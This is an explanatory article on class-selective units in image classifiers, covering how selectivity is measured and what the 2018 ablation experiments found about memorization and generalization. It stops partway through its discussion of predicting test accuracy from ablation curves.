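# Class-Selective Units in Image Classifiers and Whether They Matter for Generalization

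## Units, classes and the question of importance

A class-selective unit is a component of an image classifier that responds far more strongly to images of one class, such as cats, than to images of other classes. Such units arise in ordinary training. People trying to explain a network tended to start with them because a "cat neuron" has an obvious description and most other units don't. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reported that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much accuracy a network loses when the unit is removed. Researchers have since disagreed about whether class selectivity matters for generalization, meaning a network's accuracy on images outside its training set.

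### From pixels to classes

An image classifier takes in an image's pixel values and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. It does this through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard arrangement, in which the layers nearest the image are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter slides across the layer's input, and at every position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a grid called a feature map, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. The layer then applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, max(x, 0), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A pooling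 step often follows, which shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

The last few layers are fully connected, meaning every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer below. At the top, a softmax function exponentiates the class scores and divides each result by the total of the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1.

A unit is one neuron in a fully connected layer and one whole feature map in a convolutional layer. The map counts as one unit because all its neurons apply the same filter, each at a different position, and so, as *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) points out, they respond most strongly to the same kind of pattern. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, for example, produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 values, so its 290,400 values make up 96 units. Researchers average a feature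 map's values over all positions to get a single response to an image.

The output layer has one unit per class, and a classifier is accurate to the extent that each unit's activation is high for its own class and low for the rest. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) excludes this layer from its analysis because it has to be class-selective by definition. The dispute is about the hidden layers, where the ordinary training objective does not require any unit to respond to one class rather than several.

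That objective is the training loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training images. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Each training step takes a small batch of images, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

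A low training loss does not guarantee generalization, which is usually measured by test accuracy, the share of correct answers on images held back from training. A large network can reach nearly perfect accuracy on training images with shuffled labels without generalizing at all, because the labels follow no pattern and it can only memorize each image. A unit could therefore matter a great deal to a network's performance on its training images and still have nothing to do with generalization. Morcos and colleagues used networks trained on shuffled labels as a comparison case.

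Two common training techniques, dropout and batch normalization, are relevant to how much a network depends on individual units. Dropout sets a new random selection of a layer's units to zero at each training step, so the network has to cope with missing units, though only up to about the fraction removed. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each unit's activations by their mean and variance over the current batch of images, then applies a scale and an offset that the network learns. Its inventors wanted faster and steadier training, but Morcos and colleagues found that it also lowers the class selectivity of feature maps.

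Most of the experiments use a handful of standard datasets and network designs:

| Name | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| MNIST | Small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck |
| Tiny ImageNet | A reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels |
| ImageNet | About 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog |
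| Places | Photographs of scenes, with the type of place (kitchen, forest) as the label |
| AlexNet | An eight-layer convolutional network from 2012 |
| VGG | A family of deeper networks that stack many layers of small filters |
| ResNet | A family with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output; the number in a name such as ResNet18 counts layers |

### Why researchers studied single units

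AlexNet made many people want to look inside these networks. Its error rate on the 2012 ImageNet benchmark was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, but nobody could explain in detail how it achieved this. It has about 60 million parameters (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*), too many to understand by reading the weights directly. Neuroscientists already had another method, which was to pick one cell and find out what makes it fire.

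The best-known success of that method was partly an accident. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled how he and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a single cell in a cat's visual cortex while projecting spots onto the retina. They got nowhere for three or four hours. Then, as they slid in a glass slide with a black dot on it, the cell began firing rapidly. It was responding to the faint straight shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot, and only when that line was within a narrow range of angles. Hubel and Wiesel later found "complex" cells, which respond to a line at a particular angle wherever it falls in their part of the visual field. They suggested that a complex cell does this by combining input from many simpler cells that respond to the same angle at different positions.

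If each stage builds more specific detectors out of the stage below, the last stage might contain neurons that each respond to one particular person or thing and to nothing else. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the history of this idea, known as the "grandmother cell". The name comes from a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about a fictional neurosurgeon who cut out the cells that held a patient's memories of his mother and then moved on to grandmothers. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had meanwhile seriously proposed something similar under the name "gnostic units". Hubel and Wiesel doubted that such a cell existed but admitted that they had no good alternative.

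Recordings from people later revived the idea. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in patients with severe epilepsy, and researchers can use them to record single neurons while the patient looks at pictures. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes one neuron that fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. However, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and did not fire when Aniston stood beside Brad Pitt, so it was not quite a grandmother cell. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, call such neurons concept cells and interpret the extra responses as learned associations. The example also shows that selectivity is always relative to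 the images the experimenter happened to show, which applies to artificial networks too.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) cited grandmother neurons as their inspiration and tested whether a network could develop a face detector without any labels. They trained a network with a billion connections on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then measured how well a threshold on each neuron's activation separated faces from other images in a test set of 37,000. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face" and 74% for the best of 100,000 simple linear filters. When they removed images with detectable faces from the training data, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the detector depended on exposure to faces. The best neuron for cat faces reached 74.8%.

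These scores are good for single neurons trained without labels, but they are far below what a cell that responded only to faces would achieve. They also measure only how well a neuron works as a detector on its own. Le and colleagues did not remove the face neuron to test how the rest of the network would perform without it.

Enthusiasm for single units also came from pictures of what excites them. One method runs thousands of images through the network and keeps those that activate a unit most. Another, activation maximization, starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the unit's activation. Zeiler and Fergus used a third, which traces a strong activation back down through the layers to the pixels responsible for it. In their network the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth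 to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) showed a similar progression in a network called GoogLeNet, from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. This progression clearly resembles Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, and the resemblance made units look like the natural parts into which to divide a network.

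Zeiler and Fergus also reported a small result that points the other way. They covered different parts of a photograph with a grey square and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. In one photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer was responding to text on the car, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. This is only one image, but it shows that what activates a unit can differ from what the output depends on, and most of the later argument relies on that distinction.

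### Three separate questions

Claims that selective units "matter" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

**Does a trained network use its selective units?** Researchers usually test this by ablation in a single trained network. They fix a unit's activation at a constant, normally zero, and record how far accuracy falls. They then compare the fall with the unit's selectivity index, which runs from 0 (the same average response to every class) to 1 (a response to one class only). In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) reported their team's finding that cat neurons were no more important than confusing ones.

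Ablating one unit at a time can be misleading when units are redundant. Suppose five units carry the same evidence that an image contains a cat. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing because the other four remain, so an experimenter could conclude that none of the five matters. A small effect from one ablation therefore shows that the network can do without that unit, but not that it can do without the information the unit carries.

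If selectivity does not mark out important units, it is also unsettled what does. Barrett and colleagues pointed to research on pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a network to make it smaller, which had found that the summed size of a feature map's weights was one of the best signals of importance. But *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, another cut-down ImageNet, some neurons in the top tenth by weight were unimportant and some in the bottom tenth had a significant effect on performance.

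Ablation cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective units because, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, it removes a unit from a network whose other weights were trained with that unit present. Similarly, a car built with a carburettor stops if the carburettor is removed, yet plenty of cars run without one. Testing whether selectivity is necessary requires training a network without it from the start and measuring how well the network performs. Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes selectivity, or rewards it if the sign is reversed. A network may rely heavily on selective units that it would not have needed if trained differently. It may also need selectivity somewhere in its layers even though no single selective unit is indispensable.

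**Does describing selective units explain the network?** Even if a network uses and needs its selective units, a description of them may not support conclusions about the whole network. In their position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) identify three assumptions that pictures of units encourage: that the picture represents the unit's behaviour in general, that the unit is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. Each assumption can be false. They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár in which a unit responds to images of random static. A method that searches for the unit's ideal image may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that excite the unit most.

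As networks have grown, it has become harder to defend the assumption that a describable unit is typical. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examines neurons whose activation patterns recur across independently trained models, in vision models of up to 5 billion parameters and language models of up to 30 billion. These shared neurons become more selective as models get larger, but their number grows only as roughly the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the total number of neurons. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many of them, so their proportion of the network falls by more than half. The figures do not transfer directly to the convolutional networks in the table above, because the models studied are transformers and the selectivity is for features of many kinds rather than for labelled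 classes. But they suggest that the units people find easiest to describe are a shrinking minority. Outside vision, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examines TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tabular data, as it makes predictions about emergency-department patients. The search found moderately selective neurons, but none that responded almost exclusively to a single concept.

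Most experiments on image classifiers address whether a network uses its class-selective units. Researchers have ablated single units and measured the effect on overall accuracy and on accuracy for individual classes. They have also ablated larger groups to check for redundancy. Experiments that change selectivity during training, including those that do so only in the first epochs, address whether a network needs class-selective units. No single experiment settles whether these units explain a network's behaviour. That depends on the answers to the other two questions and on how much of the behaviour remains unexplained after accounting for every unit that has a description.

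## How selectivity is measured

A selectivity score summarizes a unit's responses to thousands of images as one number. There are several such scores, and they differ enough that a unit can rank near the top by one and near the bottom by another.

### The selectivity index

Most of the dispute relies on the selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience. Neuroscientists often take the difference between a cell's responses to a preferred stimulus and to an alternative, and divide it by the sum of the two responses. A cell that fires 40 times a second for one direction of motion and 10 times a second for the opposite direction scores (40 − 10)/(40 + 10) = 0.6. A cell with rates of 4 and 1 gets the same score, so the index doesn't depend on how active a cell is overall.

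For a unit in a classifier, researchers first run every test image through the network and record the unit's activation after the ReLU. If the unit is a feature map, they average over its positions. They then average over all the images of each class, which gives one class-conditional mean activation per class. If M is the highest of these means and R is the average of the rest, then

selectivity index = (M − R) / (M + R)

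When R is 0, the index s is 1. Otherwise, s is a rescaling of the ratio M/R, since M/R = (1 + s)/(1 − s). At an index of 0.6, a unit's response to its favourite class is four times its average response to the other classes, and at 0.9 it is 19 times.

The index's range of 0 to 1 depends on activations never being negative, which the ReLU guarantees. For a variant of the ReLU that lets some negative values through, Leavitt and Morcos first subtracted each unit's minimum activation. A dead unit, one that never activates, would give 0/0. Morcos and colleagues set its index to 0, and Leavitt and Morcos got the same result by adding 10⁻⁷ to the denominator. The index is differentiable and takes little compute, so it can serve as a penalty during training.

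### Three units with misleading scores

Suppose a dataset has ten equally frequent classes, and consider three units.

Unit A's average activation is 2.0 on cats and 0.5 on every other class. Its selectivity index is (2.0 − 0.5)/(2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6, which reasonably describes a unit that responds more strongly to cats but also responds to other classes.

Unit B gives exactly 1 for every image from five of the classes and 0 for every image from the other five. Its highest class mean is 1, and four of the nine remaining classes also have a mean of 1, so R is 4/9 and the index is only about 0.38. But B's output rules out half the classes, which provides one bit of information, the same amount as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one class out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so B alone provides about 30% of the information the classifier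 needs.

Unit C fires on 1% of cat images and on nothing else. R is therefore 0 and the index is 1, the highest possible score, however weakly the unit fires. But because C fires so rarely, its output carries on average about 0.003 bits about the class.

The index therefore ranks C first and B last, although B carries about 300 times as much information as C. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, noting that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score. Unit C is the opposite case. It gets a high score despite carrying little information, because the index uses only class averages. A class mean of 0.5 could come from a moderate response to every image in the class or from a very large response to a few of them.

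### Mutual information and Kullback-Leibler selectivity

Mutual information measures directly how much a unit's activation reveals about the class. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, set out the calculation. They sort a unit's activations into a few bins, call the bin T and the class Y, and count how often each combination occurs. Then

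I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y), where H(T) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)

H(T) is the entropy of the unit's output, or how unpredictable that output is. H(T | Y) is the entropy that remains once the class is known. Unit C fires on one image in a thousand overall, so H(T) is 0.0114 bits. Its entropy within the cat class is 0.0808 bits, and cats are a tenth of the images, so H(T | Y) is 0.0081 bits. Subtracting H(T | Y) from H(T) gives the 0.003 bits above.

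Entropy alone would be a poor score because a unit's activation can vary widely for reasons unrelated to the class. Mutual information excludes that variation, but it gives higher scores to units like B that split the classes evenly. In the ten-class example, a unit that fires on every cat and nothing else carries only 0.47 bits. With 1,000 equally frequent classes, a perfect detector of one class carries about 0.011 bits.

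Amjad and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, Kullback-Leibler selectivity. For each class it compares the distribution of the unit's output on that class with its distribution on all images, and it keeps the largest difference:

KL selectivity = max over y of Σ P(t | y) log₂ [P(t | y) / P(t)]

Mutual information is the average of the same quantity over the classes, weighted by how common each class is. KL selectivity is the maximum, so it is always at least as large as mutual information. The two are equal for unit B, whose ten class differences are all 1 bit, which contradicts Amjad and colleagues' claim that they are equal only when both are 0. A perfect detector of one class in ten has a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten equal classes. The measure gives little information about the other classes, though, and a unit that separates a group of classes from the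 rest can also score highly.

Both measures depend on the choice of bins. Amjad and colleagues mostly used two, which for a ReLU unit means active or inactive. If unit A is active to some degree on every image, it always falls in the same bin and scores 0 on both measures, even though its activation is clearly higher for cats. In their experiments, finer bins hardly changed the ranking of units within a layer, though in one network a difference between layers appeared with four bins but not with two.

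### Precision, class correlation and overlap with concepts

Precision is the share of a unit's top N images, the ones that activate it most strongly, that belong to the most common class among them. In the original 2015 version, people looked at each unit's top 60 images, and the researchers called the unit an object detector if more than 75% showed the same kind of object. Later studies replaced the human judges with class labels.

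Precision depends heavily on the choice of N. Leavitt and Morcos set N to the number of test images per class, which is 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Their example, which happens to match unit C, is a unit that responds to ten cat images and nothing else. Its precision would be 1 with N = 10, but with N = 1,000 the other 990 places go to images tied at 0, about a tenth of them cats, and precision falls to 0.11. A small N misses this kind of failure because the top 60 images don't show how the unit responds to the rest of the class.

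The table compares unit B, unit C and a perfect cat detector, assuming 1,000 test images per class and two bins. It omits unit A because that unit's scores depend on how its responses vary around their averages.

| Measure | Unit B (five classes) | Unit C (1% of cats) | Perfect cat detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selectivity index | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.003 bits | 0.47 bits |
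| KL selectivity | 1 bit | 0.02 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Precision, N = 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1 |

Class correlation brings in the network's output. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, compute it for unit i and class k from the unit's activation x and the probability p that the network assigns to the class:

corr(i, k) = E[(x − mean of x)(p − mean of p)] / (σₓ σₚ)

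Here E is the average over images and each σ is a standard deviation. The unit's score is its highest correlation with any class. A high score means the unit's activation rises and falls with the network's confidence in that class. A unit that helps separate several classes may correlate only weakly with each of them.

Class correlation is unsuitable for studying accuracy because it uses the network's own output. Suppose a change in training leaves every hidden unit's responses unchanged but makes the last layer worse at using them. Accuracy falls, and the predicted probabilities follow the true classes less closely, so units that follow the classes will usually correlate less with the output. A researcher would conclude that less selective networks are less accurate, although no unit had become less selective. Leavitt and Morcos rejected such measures for this reason. Scores computed only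 on correctly classified images have a similar problem, because the network's accuracy determines which images count.

Overlap with human-labelled concepts doesn't need classes at all. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, uses images in which people have marked the pixels that show each of 1,198 concepts, such as a lamp, a material or the colour red. It marks the positions where a feature map is strongly active and computes

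overlap = positions in both the active region and the concept / positions in either

Researchers call this intersection over union, or IoU. They can use it to find a bed detector in a network trained only to recognize types of room, where a class-based index might miss it. IoU only covers responses to things someone has labelled, and it needs a spatial map, so it doesn't apply to fully connected layers. The threshold is also low, since a unit counts as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04.

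### How far the measures disagree in AlexNet

Ella Gale, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues at the University of Bristol compared these measures on one trained network, AlexNet, in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019). They recorded the responses of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers to the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly. Besides the index and precision, they used a much stricter score called top-class selectivity, which is the share of a class's images that excite the unit more than any image from any other class. A score of 100% would make the unit a grandmother cell for that class.

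| Layer | Mean index | Mean index for the second-best class | Mean precision (N = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last convolutional layer (conv5) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 9.6% |
| First fully connected layer (fc6) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 12.1% |
| Second fully connected layer (fc7) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 15.4% |

Mean top-class selectivity was below 0.25% in all three layers, and no hidden unit was a grandmother cell. A longer follow-up, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), reported that 1,487 of the 2,239 fc7 units examined had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11.

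The second column of numbers is probably the strongest evidence against the index. A unit's score hardly drops when it is calculated for another class, though it should be much lower if a high score meant that the unit was specific to one class. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was orangutans. ImageNet's large number of classes helps explain this. A unit that responded equally to 100 of the 1,000 classes and to nothing else would have an index of 0.82, because the 900 classes that produce no response pull R down to about 0.1. With ten classes, responding equally to just two of them lowers the index to 0.8. An index of 0.8 on ImageNet is therefore much weaker evidence that a unit is specific to one class than the same figure on CIFAR-10.

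The index can also greatly understate a unit's selectivity. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that responds strongly to every class but always 0.1 more strongly to one of them. A simple threshold would pick out that class perfectly, yet the index is only 0.06.

Gale and colleagues' main real example is an fc6 unit that looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Its selectivity index is 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images are Monarchs. But those 59 are only about 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs in the dataset, and 72 Monarch images don't activate the unit at all. They also looked for the threshold that best separates Monarchs from other images, using informedness, which is the share of Monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The highest informedness was 0.82, and they reported that over 99% of the images above the corresponding threshold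 were not Monarchs.

That last figure is high because Monarchs are so rare in the dataset. If just 10% of the other images crossed the threshold, they would outnumber the Monarchs by more than 50 to 1. The paper calls the figure a false-alarm rate, but its methods section defines that rate as the share of non-Monarch images above the threshold, which can't exceed 18% when informedness is 0.82. The unit is therefore quite good at telling Monarchs from other images, but it is useless as a Monarch detector on its own because most of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs.

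Top-class selectivity, by contrast, can understate how selective a unit is. The best hidden unit reached 8%, while units in AlexNet's output layer, measured before the softmax, averaged only about 5%. One of the best output units, for goldfinches, reached 8.4%. By this standard, even the units that produce the network's answers aren't detectors. Gale and colleagues accepted in 2019 that the measure was too narrow, since nearly all goldfinch images activated that unit more than most other images did.

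Volunteers also judged whether sets of images made by activation maximization showed a common object. At least 80% of them saw one for 59.3% of output units, but for only 4.3% of conv5 units and 3.1% of fc6 units. Even when volunteers agreed on an object, it seldom matched the class with the highest index. For one conv5 unit, they saw dogs, but the index was highest for computer monitors.

Network Dissection, which measures how much a unit's activation overlaps with a concept, did little better. Gale and colleagues examined 49 units in VGG and GoogLeNet that it classifies as bus detectors. Each unit's average response was higher for buses than for other images, but no unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. One unit had none, even though it had the highest overlap with buses in its network. Some of the images counted as non-buses may contain a bus, because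 ImageNet gives each image only one label.

The 2019 paper suggests that these weaknesses in the index may explain why Morcos and colleagues found selective units unimportant. They probably aren't the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues repeated their ablation analysis with mutual information and got broadly similar results.

In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) found similar disagreement in a VGG network trained to recognize both faces and objects. Using a version of the index for faces, with a cut-off of 0.3 (a response roughly twice as strong to faces), they classed up to 20% of individual neurons in a layer as face-selective. Two statistical tests and d-prime, which divides the difference between two means by the spread of the responses, found at most 3%. For whole feature maps, d-prime found the most, up to 35%. The researchers also removed each map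 and ranked the maps by the resulting damage. The index agreed best with this ranking, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.29.

### Testing selectivity against chance

Some class always has the highest mean, so even a unit that responds at random gets an index above 0. Among thousands of units, a few will also get high scores by chance. To account for this, statistical tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a result as strong as the one observed.

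*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) applies such a test to hidden neurons in an image classifier. An automatic procedure first gives each neuron a candidate concept. The Mann-Whitney U test then ranks images by how strongly they activate the neuron and checks whether images of the concept rank higher than expected by chance. A neuron labeled "snowy mountain" passed (p < 0.00001), with a mean activation of 6.12 on snowy mountains and 1.04 on other images, though it was active on 54% of the other images. A "coffee and bouquet" neuron also passed (p = 0.00006), with means of 1.60 and 0.78. From these means, the index formula gives about 0.71 for the first neuron and 0.34 for the second. A significant result therefore shows that a preference is real, but the preference may be weak, and with enough images almost any preference will pass.

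Two other 2026 studies test selectivity itself, though on TabPFN, the model for tabular data, where the concepts are medical diagnoses. Knauer and Rodner start from the mutual information between each neuron and each concept. They find the share of neurons that do at least as well on that concept and take minus its logarithm, which they call surprisal. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by its total surprisal over all C concepts. If neurons and concepts were unrelated, the chance of a selectivity of s or more would be

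p = (1 − s)^(C − 1)

With ten concepts and a selectivity of 0.5, p is about 0.002 before correcting for the number of neurons and concepts searched. Knauer and Rodner make this correction by multiplying the p-value by twice the number of neuron-concept pairs. With their 2,304 neurons, this example would no longer be significant. Their best neuron passed the corrected test in two of four prediction tasks. The formula also assumes that concepts are independent, which is not true of diagnoses.

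Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, dropped that assumption by using a permutation test. They shuffled which patient went with which set of diagnoses, keeping each set intact so that related diagnoses stayed together, and recomputed every score. Repeating this many times showed what scores arise when activations and diagnoses are unrelated. To account for the size of the search, they compared each real score with the highest score in each shuffled copy. Fewer than 1% of neurons passed for both the strength of their link to a concept and their selectivity for it. The method needs only activations and labels, so it would also work on an image classifier. However, the selectivity score still depends on the list of concepts, and a shorter list tends to make every neuron look more selective.

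## Removing units one at a time: the 2018 experiments

A selectivity score describes what a unit responds to, but not whether the rest of the network uses that response. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested this by removing units from trained networks and measuring how much worse the networks became. They compared networks that generalize well with networks that generalize badly, and selective units with unselective ones in the same network. Their suggestion that selective units may be harmful combines the two sets of results and is much less secure than either set alone.

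### How the ablations worked

The team trained three kinds of network: a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They ablated a unit by clamping its activation to a fixed value and left the weights unchanged, so the other units could not learn to compensate.

Ablating a single unit gives one measurement, the change in the network's loss on test images. To measure the effect of heavier damage, the team used cumulative ablation, in which they clamped more and more units in a random order and recorded the accuracy at each step. The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance level, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. They averaged over several random orders because a single order might include important units early.

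The area under this curve summarizes a network's robustness. It is large if the network keeps its accuracy until most units are gone. Morcos and colleagues describe a network with a small area, whose accuracy collapses early, as reliant on single directions. A direction is one unit's activation or a fixed weighted sum of several units' activations.

### Which value to clamp to

Clamping a unit removes its information about the image, but it also passes a fixed value to the next layer, and a badly chosen value does further damage. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues compared clamping each unit to zero with clamping it to its mean activation over the training set. Clamping to zero did significantly less damage, so they used zero in all their experiments.

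That result is a little surprising, because the mean is the obvious guess for the least harmful constant. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives conditions under which the guess is right. The loss must be flat at the unit's actual activation on every image, and it must curve upward from there equally sharply on all of them. Take a unit that outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the other nine. If the loss rose by the square of the change in activation, clamping to 0 would raise it by 100 on one image, an average of 10 per image. Clamping to the mean, which is 1, would raise it by 81 on that image and 1 on each of the others, an average of 9.

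The mean does slightly better in this example, but it disturbs all ten images instead of one. Many small disturbances may raise a real network's loss more than this example suggests, especially when the experimenter clamps hundreds of units at once. Later layers also regularly receive zero from a ReLU unit, whenever the unit's pattern is absent.

The opposite case is a unit that outputs 5 on every image. It carries no information, and clamping it to its mean changes nothing. Clamping it to zero removes a constant that the next layer was trained with, and could do a lot of damage. Neither zero nor the mean is therefore safe for every unit. To avoid the damage from zeroing, *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) recommends replacing units with their means and adding the constant to the next layer's biases. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained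 Networks* (2025) uses the same method to shrink networks.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two kinds of damage. They call the loss of information about the image "deletion", and the misleading information that the replacement value adds "spoofing". An experimenter who wants to know how much a unit matters wants to measure deletion alone. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least damage:

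a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact network's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component clamped to a, L is the loss between the two outputs, and E is the average over inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*. This includes a value drawn at random, because its expected damage is an average of the damage from different constants, and no constant does less damage than a*. Any damage beyond that of a* from using zero, the mean or a random draw must therefore be spoofing.

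The extra damage can be large. Li and Janson tested the components of GPT-2-small, a small language model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, substituting the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero and 33.0% as much as substituting the mean. Most of the damage from zero ablation was therefore spoofing. The mean also caused less damage than zero, the reverse of the result on CIFAR-10.

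Other work suggests that the choice of replacement value matters little when units' typical activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in several language models. Where units' mean activations were close to zero, the two methods gave almost the same pattern of damage, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where many means were not close to zero, the correlation was 0.541. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed a random half of the attention neurons in a transformer image classifier. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to about 48% whether they clamped each neuron to zero, to its mean or to its most common value. Most neurons of this type have activations spread symmetrically around zero, so the three values are nearly the same.

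The networks in the dispute over selectivity use ReLU units, whose activations are never negative, so a unit's mean is above zero unless the unit is dead. The choice of clamping value can therefore matter, and zero may not treat all units equally. A highly selective unit is off for most images, so clamping it to zero doesn't change the network's response to them. An unselective unit may be on for nearly every image, so clamping it to zero puts the next layer in a state that was rare in training. Some of the measured damage would then be spoofing, which would make unselective units look more important than they are. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the mean only for cumulative ablation, and that comparison can't rule out this bias.

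More recent studies often test several replacement values for ablated activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its main analysis with three methods, including one that substitutes the activation from a matched alternative input.

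### Networks that memorize are easier to damage

Morcos and colleagues first used cumulative ablation to compare networks that had learned real patterns with networks that had memorized their training data. They shuffled the labels of some or all of the training images, so that a network could fit the shuffled labels only by memorizing them. They plotted the ablation curves using training accuracy, because a network trained on fully shuffled labels does no better than chance on test images even before any units are removed.

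The researchers expected ablation to damage memorizing networks more than networks that had learned patterns. A network that has found a pattern can store one rule that covers many images, while a network that memorizes has to store something for each image and so uses more of its capacity. Ablating a random unit in a memorizing network is therefore more likely to remove something it needs.

The results agreed with this on all three datasets. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster as the team removed units, though more shuffling didn't always mean a faster loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the team also added random noise to all units, scaled to each unit's variance. This pushes the activations in arbitrary directions instead of along the axis of one unit. The memorizing networks again lost more accuracy, so their fragility isn't specific to removing whole units.

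*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar difference for single images. The researchers gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, trained networks until they had memorized them, and then searched for the smallest set of units whose removal would change the network's prediction on a given image. Changing the prediction took significantly fewer removals for mislabelled images than for correctly labelled ones, often only about five neurons or channels. These units were scattered over many layers. If each memorized image depends on its own small set of units, random ablation will destroy the memorized labels one after another, which would produce the early decline that Morcos and colleagues saw.

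Maini and colleagues also showed that training can control where a network memorizes. They set aside some units for memorization and assigned each training image a subset of them, which was switched on only when that image came up in training. When they removed all of these units from a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on the mislabelled images fell from 99% to 3%, with only a minor effect on the correctly labelled ones. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, although the networks were designed to keep memorization separate.

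### Predicting test accuracy from ablation curves

A network trained on shuffled labels has to memorize them, so those experiments couldn't show whether generalization is linked to robustness in ordinary training. To test this, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with its correct labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five that generalized best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalized worst.

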